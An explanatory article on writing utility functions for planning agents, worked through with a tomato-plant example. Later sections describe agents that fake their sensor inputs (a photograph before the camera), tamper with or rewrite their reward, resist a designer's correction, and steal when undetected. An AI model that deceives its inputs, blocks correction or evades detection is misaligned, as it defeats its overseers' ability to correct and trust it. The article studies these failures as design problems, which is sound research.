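# Writing the utility function for a planning agent

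## How a planner turns written utilities into actions

A planning agent is a computer program that chooses what to do by predicting what its actions would lead to. It uses a model of its surroundings to simulate many courses of action, scores each one, and acts on the one with the highest score. Chess programs and many robot controllers work this way. The score comes from a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that might happen. A designer who writes that rule by hand decides what the program works towards, because the rest of the program only looks for actions that make the number large.

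Several fields contributed to the subject, and they use different terms. Economists speak of utility, control engineers of cost, and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of programs that improve by trial and error) of reward. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, trace the shared mathematical framework, the Markov decision process, to around 1950 to 1960, when operations researchers extended route-finding on graphs to actions with uncertain results. A Markov decision process has three parts: a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for moving from one state to another. The current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Here, "planner" means an agent of the kind just described, and "intrinsic utility" means a number that the designer's function assigns to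 a step, a state or a history for its own sake.

### The planning loop

The planner runs in a loop. It estimates the current state of the world, generates candidate sequences of actions, and predicts the results of each sequence. It then adds up the utilities of those results, executes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, and plans again from the resulting state.

A planner rarely observes everything relevant to its decision, so it keeps a running summary. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update as $z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, where the new summary depends on the old one, the action just taken and the latest observation. If a single observation reveals the whole state, the summary is the state and the update is trivial.

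With two actions to choose from and a horizon of 4 (meaning the planner adds up utilities over the next 4 steps), there are 16 candidate sequences, and a program can try them all. Each further step doubles the number, which passes a billion at 30 steps, and a motor that accepts any torque offers infinitely many choices at every step. Practical planners therefore try only a sample of the possible sequences. The simplest solver in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for research on such planners, starts from one nominal sequence, makes the other candidates by adding random noise to it, scores them all with the model and returns the one with the best score. The cross-entropy method works in rounds. It keeps the best few candidates from each round, fits a bell curve to them and draws the next batch from that curve, so the search narrows toward sequences that score well.

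The planner in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) draws 300 candidate sequences a round, keeps the best 10 and runs 15 rounds, so it simulates 4,500 sequences before it executes one action. On a navigation test, the same planner uses 120 candidates and a single round, looking two seconds ahead.

The world model then predicts what would follow from each candidate action sequence, and the utility function scores the prediction. This function can take unexpected forms, such as a comparison with a picture of the goal. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) works from camera images, and in its basic version the user supplies that picture. A neural network turns the picture into a grid of 256 vectors with 1,280 numbers each. The cost of a candidate sequence is the mean squared difference between those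 numbers and the ones the world model predicts for the end of the sequence. This still fits the general scheme, with a utility of zero at every step except the last.

Engineers call the whole procedure model predictive control, or receding-horizon control. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that each plan is "open loop", meaning that it fixes the actions in advance and doesn't allow for surprises. The planner gets feedback by observing the world again before the next step, which the book gives as the reason the method often succeeds with inaccurate models.

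Some designs give each step of the loop its own module. In slides by LeCun (2022), a perception module estimates the state, a world model predicts future states, a cost module computes "discomfort", and an actor searches for the best sequence of actions. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that the cost module is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in each action would change the cost. The planner can use that calculation, as well as sampling, to improve a sequence. The cost module also contains a critic, a trained component that predicts future costs.

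### The return

The total that the planner maximises is the return of a sequence. Suppose first that the world model is deterministic, so that taking action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the same next state, $f(s,a)$. Write $u(s,a,s')$ for the intrinsic utility of the step from $s$ to $s'$ by way of $a$. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the return is

$$U_H(s_0; a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, u(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t).$$

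The number $\gamma$ is the discount factor. It lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies utility once for every step of delay, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a utility of 10 that arrives after three steps of delay counts as 7.29 today. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting. The planner finds

$$(a_0^*,\dots,a_{H-1}^*) = \arg\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} U_H(s_0; a_0,\dots,a_{H-1})$$

and executes $a_0^*$ alone. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, call this sum the truncated return, because it leaves out everything after step $H$. To the planner, a disaster or a windfall at step $H+1$ does not exist.

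Much of classical AI planning uses a narrower objective, which Koenig and colleagues describe as reaching a goal state at the least total cost. The costs often represent one scarce resource, such as time or energy. Every acceptable plan must reach the goal. The sum above has no such requirement, so the planner will give up any outcome, however much the designer cares about it, if the other terms outweigh it.

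### A tomato plant

In a small example, a planner looks after one tomato plant, which passes through three growing days (G1, G2 and G3), then Flower, then Fruit. Each day the planner either tends the plant or waits. Tending subtracts 0.1 from utility and moves the plant to its next state. Waiting changes neither the utility nor the plant's state. Arriving at Fruit adds 10. The next day, somebody picks the fruit whatever the planner does, and the plant returns to G1 with no change in utility.

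If the plant is in G1 and the planner has a horizon of 4 with no discounting, there are 16 possible action sequences. The 14 that mix tending and waiting lose between 0.1 and 0.3 and never reach Fruit. Waiting four times yields 0. Tending four times loses 0.4 but reaches Fruit on the last step, for a return of $10 - 0.4 = 9.6$, so the planner tends.

With the horizon shortened to 3, no sequence of actions gets from G1 to Fruit, so the 10 never enters any sum. Each tending subtracts 0.1 and waiting throughout returns 0, so the planner waits. The next morning the plant is still in G1 and the calculation comes out the same, so the planner keeps waiting forever. If a neighbour tended the plant once and moved it to G2, the same planner would find a plan worth 9.7, carry it through to Fruit, and then stop tending once the plant was back in G1.

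A full cycle takes five days, four of tending and one of picking, and earns 9.6, or 1.92 a day. The planner with the shorter horizon earns nothing, although it has the same utility function and an equally accurate model.

Even the longer horizon can cause a problem. In G2 the planner with horizon 4 has a day to spare, so it gets the same return, 9.7, whether it tends three times and lets the picking follow or waits a day first. Without discounting the plans tie, and a program that broke ties in favour of waiting would wait in G2 forever, because the same tie recurs every day. Any discount factor between 0 and 1 removes the problem, since postponing the harvest by a day multiplies the plan's whole return by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the prompt plan is worth 9.50 and the postponed one 9.41. Koenig and colleagues remark that in practice people often discount "purely for mathematical convenience",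 but here a mild discount also keeps such a program from waiting forever. From here on, the undiscounted planner breaks ties by acting sooner.

The example also shows why the planner executes only the first action of each plan. In Flower, its best four-day plan is to tend, let the picking happen, and then wait twice in G1, because two days are too few to reach Fruit again. Following the whole plan would waste those two days. Instead, once the plant is back in G1, the planner calculates a new four-day plan that reaches the next harvest.

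### When results are uncertain

Suppose tending works only four times in five and otherwise leaves the plant where it was, with a penalty of 0.1 either way. The model now supplies probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ instead of a single next state, and the planner maximises expected return. It can do this in two ways, which can give different answers.

The planner can go on comparing fixed sequences and pick the one with the highest average. From G1 with horizon 4, tending four times reaches Fruit with probability $0.8^4 = 0.4096$, for an expected return of $4.096 - 0.4 = 3.70$. Or the planner can compare policies. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state and, when the horizon is finite, for every number of steps remaining. A policy can react: after one failure Fruit is out of reach within the four days, so the sensible rule is to stop paying for tending. That saves about 0.1 on average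 and raises the expected return to 3.80. In symbols, the planner computes for each action

$$Q_H(s,a) = \max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, u(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then follow policy } \mu\right]$$

and takes the action with the largest $Q_H$. Sorg and colleagues call an agent that calculates this exactly a full finite-horizon planner. They note that the method is intractable in practice, because the tree of possibilities grows exponentially with the horizon. Comparing sequences is cheaper, and replanning recovers some of what it gives up.

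In this case both methods choose to tend, but neither plan describes what happens next. The policy worth 3.80 includes giving up after a failure. Yet after a failure in G1, the planner looks ahead over four new days, calculates the same expected return as before and tends again. It therefore keeps tending until the plant fruits, which takes five days on average. Predicting a planner's behavior requires working through the loop, because the plan it chooses at one moment is a poor guide to what it will do later.

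### Objective, utility, value and training signal

Four different things go by the name of "reward" or "goal" in discussions of such agents, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The true objective is what the designer wants. The written utility is what the code computes. In the plant example the designer may want good tomatoes for the household, while the function records arrivals at a state called Fruit. Sorg and colleagues build the distinction into their mathematics by giving the designer an objective reward function $R_O$ and the agent a reward function $R$ of its own. The best function to give the agent is then

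$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{R_O}(h) \mid G(U_R),\, M\,\right],$$

where $h$ is the history that results when agent $G$, planning with $R$, acts in environment $M$. The designer's function does the judging and the agent's function does the steering. It is natural to assume that $R$ should simply copy $R_O$, and for a planner with an exact model and no limit on its horizon no other function does better. The planner with horizon 3 shows how the assumption fails for a limited agent: it has a faithful copy of the objective and never harvests anything. One remedy is to add a leaf value, an estimate of what lies beyond the last step, to every truncated plan.

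The value of a state is the utility expected to follow from it, as distinct from the utility of being in it. In the introductory chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since values are predictions of reward, but add that an agent should choose actions by value. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls. The table illustrates the difference with the plant, giving each state's value on the assumption that the planner tends it every day forever, tending never fails, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

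| State | Utility of arriving, before the cost of tending | Value once there |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0 | 17.0 |
| G2 | 0 | 19.0 |
| G3 | 0 | 21.2 |
| Flower | 0 | 23.6 |
| Fruit | 10 | 15.3 |

Flower has the highest value even though its utility is zero, because a harvest is one day away. Fruit is the only state with positive utility, but it has the lowest value because the planner has already received the 10 by the time the plant is there, and the next harvest is five days off. If a designer entered the numbers from the value column as intrinsic utilities, received again every day, the planner would have good reason to leave the plant in Flower.

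Reward can also serve purely as a training signal, as in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, which involves no planning. A training program lets a policy act, records the rewards, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that preceded high reward more probable. Once training ends, the engineer can delete the reward function and the policy will run exactly as before, whereas a planner still needs its utility function to choose actions.

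The two kinds of agent behave differently when circumstances change. If the price of tomatoes collapses and the designer lowers the 10 to 0.2, the planner compares $0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$ with 0 at its next decision in G1 and waits. A policy trained to tend in every growing state keeps tending until someone retrains it. LeCun's slides include both arrangements. In "Mode 1" a policy module computes the action directly from the perceived state, and in "Mode 2" the agent plans.

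Whether a policy trained on reward also pursues reward is disputed. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor describes a choice between two levers, of which only the left one pays. A simple network without inputs or memory learns to choose left, and still does so if the levers are swapped after training stops. A recurrent network, which has memory and receives the history of its own rewards, picks the wrong lever a handful of times after the swap and then switches, with no change to its parameters. The same simple kind of training has therefore produced a network that tracks reward. The contributor concludes that no sharp line separates the two kinds of system and that the details of network, data and training settle each case. That seems right as an account of what networks can learn, but how often large trained systems learn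 to track reward is an empirical question that the lever example doesn't answer.

The dispute hardly arises for a planner with a written utility function, because its code explicitly maximises that function. Another contributor to the thread makes this point about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches future positions for moves with a high estimated chance of winning.

### Plans nobody had in mind

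The planner acts on what the utility function and the model imply together, which few designers can work out in advance. Suppose the plant's keeper has a third action, "replace", which has a shop deliver a plant already in fruit. The function subtracts a delivery fee of 2 but not the price of the plant, because the designer never thought about buying plants. Each replacement therefore scores $10 - 2 = 8$ on the day. Over four days the planner can replace the plant, let the fruit be picked, and then do both again, for a return of 16 compared with 9.6 from tending, so it stops tending the plant immediately. If the shop charges the household 15 for the plant on top of the delivery fee, every purchase that the function scores at +8 loses 7 by the true objective.

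The missing price did no harm while the planner could only tend and wait, because no plan involved buying anything. A designer who tested the function then would have found no fault in it.

An error in the model can cause trouble even when the utility function is exactly right. With only two actions again, suppose the model's one mistake is to predict that a plant in Flower will turn to Fruit without tending. In Flower, the planner compares a predicted 10 for waiting with 9.9 for tending, so it waits. The next day the plant is still in Flower. The planner observes this correctly, plans again with the same model, and waits again, because replanning corrects the estimate of the state but doesn't change the model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* credits the method with robustness, which therefore covers errors that the next observation corrects, such as a plant that grew more slowly than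 predicted, but not a model error that distorts the same choice every day, unless another part of the program revises the model.

In the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a contributor argues that LeCun's proposed agent is "an optimizer by design", so much depends on how people specify its cost module, and many naive specifications would lead to catastrophe in a sufficiently advanced system. The contributor's example is a cost on human pain. Whoever writes that cost presumably wants plans that involve medicine and accident prevention. But the function ranks plans only by the pain that the model predicts, and a plan that keeps everyone permanently unconscious, or leaves nobody alive, reduces the predicted pain to zero.

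## Choosing what the utility function reads: sensors, the modelled world or the agent itself

A function that scores plans by predicted pain needs something inside the program that represents pain. The plant's keeper has a smaller version of this problem, because the rule "Arriving at Fruit adds 10" is about a plant that the program can't access directly. The program has sensor readings, a world model that infers the plant's condition from them, and its own plans and calculations. A designer can connect the utility function to any of these, and the choice changes which plans score highest.

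### Utilities of observations

Sensor readings are the easiest input to connect. Suppose a camera points at the plant and the function adds 10 for every day that ends with fruit in the picture. The plant carries fruit for only one day before somebody picks it, so the totals stay the same as before, and tending from G1 returns 9.6 over four days. Now suppose the planner can also hang a photograph of a fruiting plant in front of the lens, which subtracts 0.1 from the total. The camera then shows fruit every evening. The planner hangs the photograph on the first day and then waits, which returns $4 \times 10 - 0.1 = 39.9$ over four days and leaves the plant in G1. A more accurate world model wouldn't help, because the planner already predicts correctly what the camera will show.

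In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would behave like this. They imagined a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent alter its inputs before they reach it. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ acts on the world, which returns the observation $o^e_t$, and $d_t$ is a small program that rewrites that observation, so the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. No computer could run it, but it plans flawlessly, so any odd behaviour must come from the utility function.

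| Agent | Utility | Use of the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number contained in the latest observation | Sets the reward to its maximum, 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1, once only, when the observations satisfy a goal; half as much for each step of delay | Fakes the observations when that is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each input it predicts correctly | Feeds itself an easily predicted sequence |
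| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the more hypotheses about the world its history rules out | Doesn't use it consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent the argument is a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per step without the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, a bound that grants full reward wherever there is no box. The agent uses the box once

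$$p > p\,\bar r + (1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If the agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step without the box, the threshold is two thirds. If it gets 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. An agent that explores an environment containing such a box can become more certain than that, so a higher reward without the box only delays the switch. The goal-seeking agent compares the number of steps needed to fake success with the number needed to achieve it. If these are two and five, it uses the box as soon as $p$ exceeds $2^{2-5}$, or one in eight.

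The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from steady use of the box, because a message it wrote itself rules out no hypotheses about the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best suited to general artificial intelligence, though their arguments are mostly informal. Hibbard (2011) objects in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent's utility is very specialised, and that designers need a method that works for many purposes. A household that wants tomatoes, for example, has little use for an agent that only collects information.

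In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets its own input to 0. The box fixes the reinforcement-learning agent's reward at 1, so the agent can lose reward only by turning into the simpleton. Its best behavior is therefore the same as that of an agent whose utility depends only on keeping its code intact.

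*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the observed reward as $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $\check r$ is the "inner" reward that an untouched sensor would report and $d_s$ is any distortion the current state of the world introduces. An agent that maximises $r$ can do so by raising $\check r$ or by changing $d_s$, and we can't tell from $r$ alone which it did.

How much an agent loses by distorting its inputs depends on which inputs its utility function reads. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward signal and still see everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to corrupt the observations they rely on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) argues that if the agent and its reward function share one set of observations, the agent's need for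 information discourages tampering to some extent. A separate sensor for the reward function removes that deterrent, so a designer who installs a second camera just for scoring may make the photograph trick more attractive.

### Utilities of the modelled state

Hibbard's alternative computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its surroundings from its history of actions and observations, and the function then assigns utility to states of that model. For a history $h$ and a learned model $q$,

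$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h,z),$$

where $z$ runs over the sequences of hidden states that the model considers possible. In the plant example, the function would add 10 times the probability that the plant has just reached Fruit. The world model covers the photograph too, and predicts a camera that shows fruit in front of a plant that is still in G1. Hanging the photograph now scores −0.1, and the planner tends.

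In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden switch keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent sees the switch on a display, which it can override with any value it chooses. It earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch's present value. An agent that leaves the display alone is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of $(1+1+1+0.5)/4 = 0.875$. An agent that keeps overriding the display loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. An agent can learn that the switch and the display are different things by overriding the display for a step or two. When it stops, the display shows the old value again, so something other than the display must have stored it.

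Such an agent therefore has a reason to keep its sensors working. In the version of the plant example where tending sometimes fails, reacting to each day's result was worth 3.80 and following a fixed sequence was worth 3.70. A planner without a camera can only follow a fixed sequence, so the camera is worth about 0.10.

The reason no longer applies when the model already predicts everything. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world places no extra value on further observation. He presents his case as two examples and does not claim to have proved it for a broad class of agents.

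In Hibbard's scheme, the designer writes a utility function over modelled states before the agent has learned its model, so the function has to contain specifications that will later match something in the model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the program to find both John Smith and his health among unlabelled variables. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard considers a model-based function impossible to write if the designer knows nothing about the environment, but he adds that a function of observations would then be hard to define as well.

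The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. For a planner, errors that raise its score are more troublesome. Suppose the model infers Fruit from round red shapes on the stem, and the planner can tie plastic tomatoes to the plant. The camera works perfectly, but the inferred state is wrong, and the function adds 10. Everitt and colleagues attach the same condition to what they call belief-based rewards, which remove the incentive to tamper with inputs only if the reward function accurately determines from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. A function of the whole history of actions and observations could in principle do at least as well, since a belief state only summarises that history.

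Reading the right state accurately does not correct the value the designer assigned to it. The planner that bought fruiting plants from a shop read the plant's condition accurately.

### When the model changes its terms

A designer usually writes the utility function once, but a useful world model keeps learning and may eventually replace the variables that the function refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the name "ontological crisis" for this event, where "ontology" means the set of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world. Its example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If engineers give the agent a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the utility function no longer has the inputs it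 was defined on.

De Blanc's proposal is to translate. If $U$ assigns utilities to states of the old model and $\phi$ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old ones, then applying $\phi$ first and $U$ second gives utilities for the new states. To find $\phi$ he looks for a pair of maps, $\phi$ and a near-inverse $\phi^{-1}$, that let each model stand in for the other. Write $T^x$ for the table of probabilities with which action $x$ moves a model between states, and $A$ for the table of what the agent sees in each state, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. He wants

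$$\phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi \approx T_1^x \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_0\,\phi \approx A_1,$$

and the same in the other direction. A search program then adjusts the maps to make the total mismatch small, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two left-hand cells of the old corridor to the two left-hand cells of the new one, did the same for the two right-hand cells, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

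This goal was easy to translate because the agent's sensors single out the right end. If the goal had been the old second cell, the same map would assign 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one, and it is hard to say whether that is correct. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, and he describes the computation as intractable for large ones.

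Structure alone can also be insufficient to determine what the designer meant. Suppose the plant's world model learns to split Fruit into green fruit and ripe fruit. The household wants ripe tomatoes, but the old utility function doesn't distinguish them from green ones because the designer never did. A map that matches states by how they behave and look may divide the 10 between the two states or assign it all to green fruit.

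Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC (2025), a robot planner, specifies its goal with a picture instead of names. Like the camera-based planner described earlier, it scores each plan by the distance between the predicted result and the goal picture, both represented in a trained network's numerical encoding. If engineers retrain the network, they can encode the picture again, so the goal still refers to the same thing. But the network determines which differences count as large. It might place a fruiting plant at dusk further from a sunlit picture of fruit than a bare plant in the same sunlight, and the designer can't correct that by editing a line of the function. LeCun's design can have the same problem, because its fixed intrinsic cost reads a state estimate supplied by trained modules.

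Despite the learned representation, this kind of scoring also remains close to a utility function over observations, because the planner still compares one picture with another. If its world model could predict the effect of holding the goal photograph up to the lens, that plan would get a nearly perfect score.

A designer could avoid ontological crises by defining utility on sensor readings, whose format stays the same however the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the world and the agent may manipulate it. Defining utility on modelled states discourages the agent from deluding itself in this way, but the function can lose its meaning when the model improves, so the designer has to accept one risk or the other.

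### When the planner can change its utility function

The utility function is data on a computer, and a capable planner may be able to change it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the result depends on how the planner scores a future in which its function has changed. The paper compares three agents in a model where each action includes both something done in the world and a choice of utility function for the next step. The "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by the function it will have at that point. The "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. The "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but predicts that changing the function will change its later actions.

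The plant example shows the difference. Suppose the planner can also install a new utility function alongside any day's action, without losing any utility by doing so. The new function adds 10 every day regardless of the plant and still subtracts 0.1 for tending, so a planner with that function would never tend. Starting from G1 with a horizon of 4, the three agents calculate as follows.

| Agent | Best return if it rewrites on day one | Best return if it never rewrites | Choice |
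|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 40 | 9.6 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 9.6 | 9.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0 | 9.6 | Declines |

The paper proves each result in general. After any history, it is optimal for the hedonistic agent to switch to a utility function that always returns the maximum. The ignorant agent has no preference about whether to modify itself and may damage itself by accident. Every policy that the realistic agent might switch to along its actual path does as well as its initial policy, judged by the original utility function. This last result improves on a similar one by Hibbard, which also required the assumption that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain.

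The guarantee applies to agents that add up utility over an infinite discounted future, so it doesn't always cover planners with a short horizon. In Flower, the realistic planner with horizon 4 scores both "tend and rewrite" and "tend" alone at 9.9, because the next harvest is beyond its horizon. It therefore has no reason to protect its utility function for the sake of that harvest.

Protection also has a drawback, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge: a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers got the function wrong. Consider again the planner that bought plants from the shop because its function left out their price. Suppose the designer is about to add the price while the plant is in G1. The planner expects buying to yield 16 over four days under its present function. After the correction it would tend the plant instead, which yields only 9.6 under the present function.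 The planner therefore does better by blocking the correction whenever doing so loses it less than 6.4, and the better its model of the designer, the more ways it can find to do this.

The 2019 paper on reward tampering studies the same choice in a small grid world. The agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area, and each object earns +1 or −1. Each kind of object has a tile that flips the sign of its reward when the agent steps on it. The reward function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds, and a visit to the user corrects it. A standard agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, sets both signs to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. An agent that scores the future by its present function and foresees its own later choices leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user. An agent that scores by its present function but ignores how a change would affect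 its later choices neither touches the tiles nor avoids the user.

That last design is essentially the "ignorant" agent from the 2016 paper, which treated the agent's indifference as a hazard. Everitt and colleagues now count it as an advantage, because an indifferent agent doesn't obstruct a correction. They say the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. Their result assumes that the stored function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the function itself. An indifferent agent also doesn't prepare for a new goal, so its actions may leave it unable to achieve one.

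Many practical planners ignore changes to their own utility function, even if their designers never decided that they should. A planner that compares fixed sequences of actions scores each one as though it will carry out the whole sequence. Rewriting the function partway through therefore doesn't affect the predicted total, unless the world model also predicts the planner's own later decisions.

Everitt and colleagues describe another approach, in which the agent treats the intended utility function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Such an agent gains nothing by corrupting the evidence if the designer has correctly specified how feedback relates to what the user wants. It does have a reason to gather more evidence, and Everitt and colleagues note that this could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

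None of these designs for guarding the utility function protects its inputs. The 2016 paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a command that sets its utility to a constant. A realistic agent declines to use the command, but the theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to report a win. The 2019 paper therefore combines the two remedies by having the agent score futures with its present utility function and compute that function on its beliefs.

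### Reading the agent's plans and thoughts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, classifies reward functions by whether they depend on what happens inside the agent. He calls a function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent does and the results, and he puts almost every function in the reinforcement-learning literature in this class. A curiosity bonus is one of the few exceptions.

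Byrnes's argument against behaviorist functions concerns agents that learn their motives from reward. An overseer who penalises theft can penalise only the thefts they detect, so a penalty for stealing and a penalty for getting caught produce the same training signal. Undetected theft may even earn reward. Byrnes expects the agent to end up averse to getting caught, and so to cooperate until it finds a chance to misbehave undetected.

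The same weakness appears in a written utility. Suppose the function adds 10 when the planner takes a neighbour's fruiting plant and subtracts 20 if the neighbour complains. By day the chance of a complaint is one in two, so the expected score for stealing is $10 - 10 = 0$. At night the chance is one in 20 and the expected score is $10 - 1 = 9$, so the planner steals at night. If the function instead subtracts 20 whenever the world model represents a theft, the score is −10 at any hour. Hibbard's functions are in this sense outside Byrnes's behaviorist class, because the inferred state they read is part of the agent.

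Byrnes's main evidence that internal states can usefully feed a reward function comes from people. Someone who learns that a distant friend is suffering feels bad at the thought, even though they can't see or hear the friend. He compares this with fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people would learn to stop the unpleasant feeling by shutting their eyes, a solution similar to the one found by the planner with the photograph. He proposes that the brain contains a learned detector for other people, which updates only when a person is present but also responds to thoughts of absent people. Because the detector isn't retrained while people are absent, most people don't gradually stop caring about absent friends.

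A detector of thoughts is another learned component, and it makes mistakes. Penalising the thoughts it recognises also favours versions of the same thoughts that it misses. A planner that searches thousands of candidate plans applies this pressure at every decision, even without training, because a harmful plan that the detector misses keeps its full score. Byrnes acknowledges a related danger, that continued training could fit an agent's motives to the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's errors. Pausing the updates in selected situations, as he thinks the brain does, could limit this, but he concedes that it creates new problems. The result then depends on the order in which the agent had its experiences, and someone has to work out how a concept that stopped developing should apply to unfamiliar cases.

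The human evidence also supports the approach less than it first appears to. Byrnes notes that people differ in the strength of their innate drives and that extreme settings go badly, so a designer who copied the mechanism would still have to find workable settings by experiment. The test environment would differ from the world, and an agent that passed the test might care about other AI systems but be indifferent to people. Byrnes offers the approach as a research direction and says he doesn't have a complete design.

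He also remarks that a designer who could fully express the right motivation in executable code could put that code straight into the planner, without reward training. Such code would have to find the variables that represent a person, or what that person wants, in a model that learned its own terms. Descriptions of good motives, even mathematical ones, tend to leave out how to do this.

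## Choosing how utilities are added up and over how long

Even if the function can read the plant's true condition from the world model, the designer still has to decide how to combine the numbers for separate days. So far the planner has added them up, which assumes that the worth of one day's events doesn't depend on other days, but in many households it does. A family might enjoy one harvest of tomatoes a week and give most of a second one away, so the first is worth 10 to them and the second only 2. A function that reads only the plant's present state adds 10 both times.

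### When preferences fit a sum

In 2004 the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. Murphy says that whether it is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out exactly which goals can be expressed this way.

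They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. Four conditions on these preferences come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
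- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some weighting of the coin makes the designer indifferent between B and a toss for A or C. No outcome is infinitely bad.

If all four hold, there is a utility $u$ over whole histories whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. This $u$ is already a sum of rewards if the reward for a step $t$ after history $h$ is the change it makes in utility, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. But computing each reward then requires a complete record of the past, which a limited agent may be unable to keep.

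A reward that depends on the latest step alone needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take a step $t$ and two possible futures, $A$ and $B$. Putting $t$ in front of both must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a number $\gamma(t)$, from 0 to 1, that depends only on $t$:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[\,u(A)-u(B)\,].$$

They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when they have a utility of the form $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$. Applying this formula repeatedly gives a discounted sum whose discount may vary from step to step.

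The family with too many tomatoes breaks the fifth condition. Let $t$ be a tomato harvest, $A$ another tomato harvest and $B$ an idle day. The preference for $A$ over $B$ is worth 10 by itself and 2 after $t$, so $\gamma(t)$ would have to be 0.2. Now let $A$ be a cucumber harvest, which is worth 5 to the family however many tomatoes they have. The preference is then worth 5 with or without $t$, so $\gamma(t)$ would have to be 1. The designer can repair this by recording the week's harvests in the state. A second tomato harvest in a week is then a different step from the first and can have a utility of 2. This often works, but every item added to the state gives the planner more states to consider.

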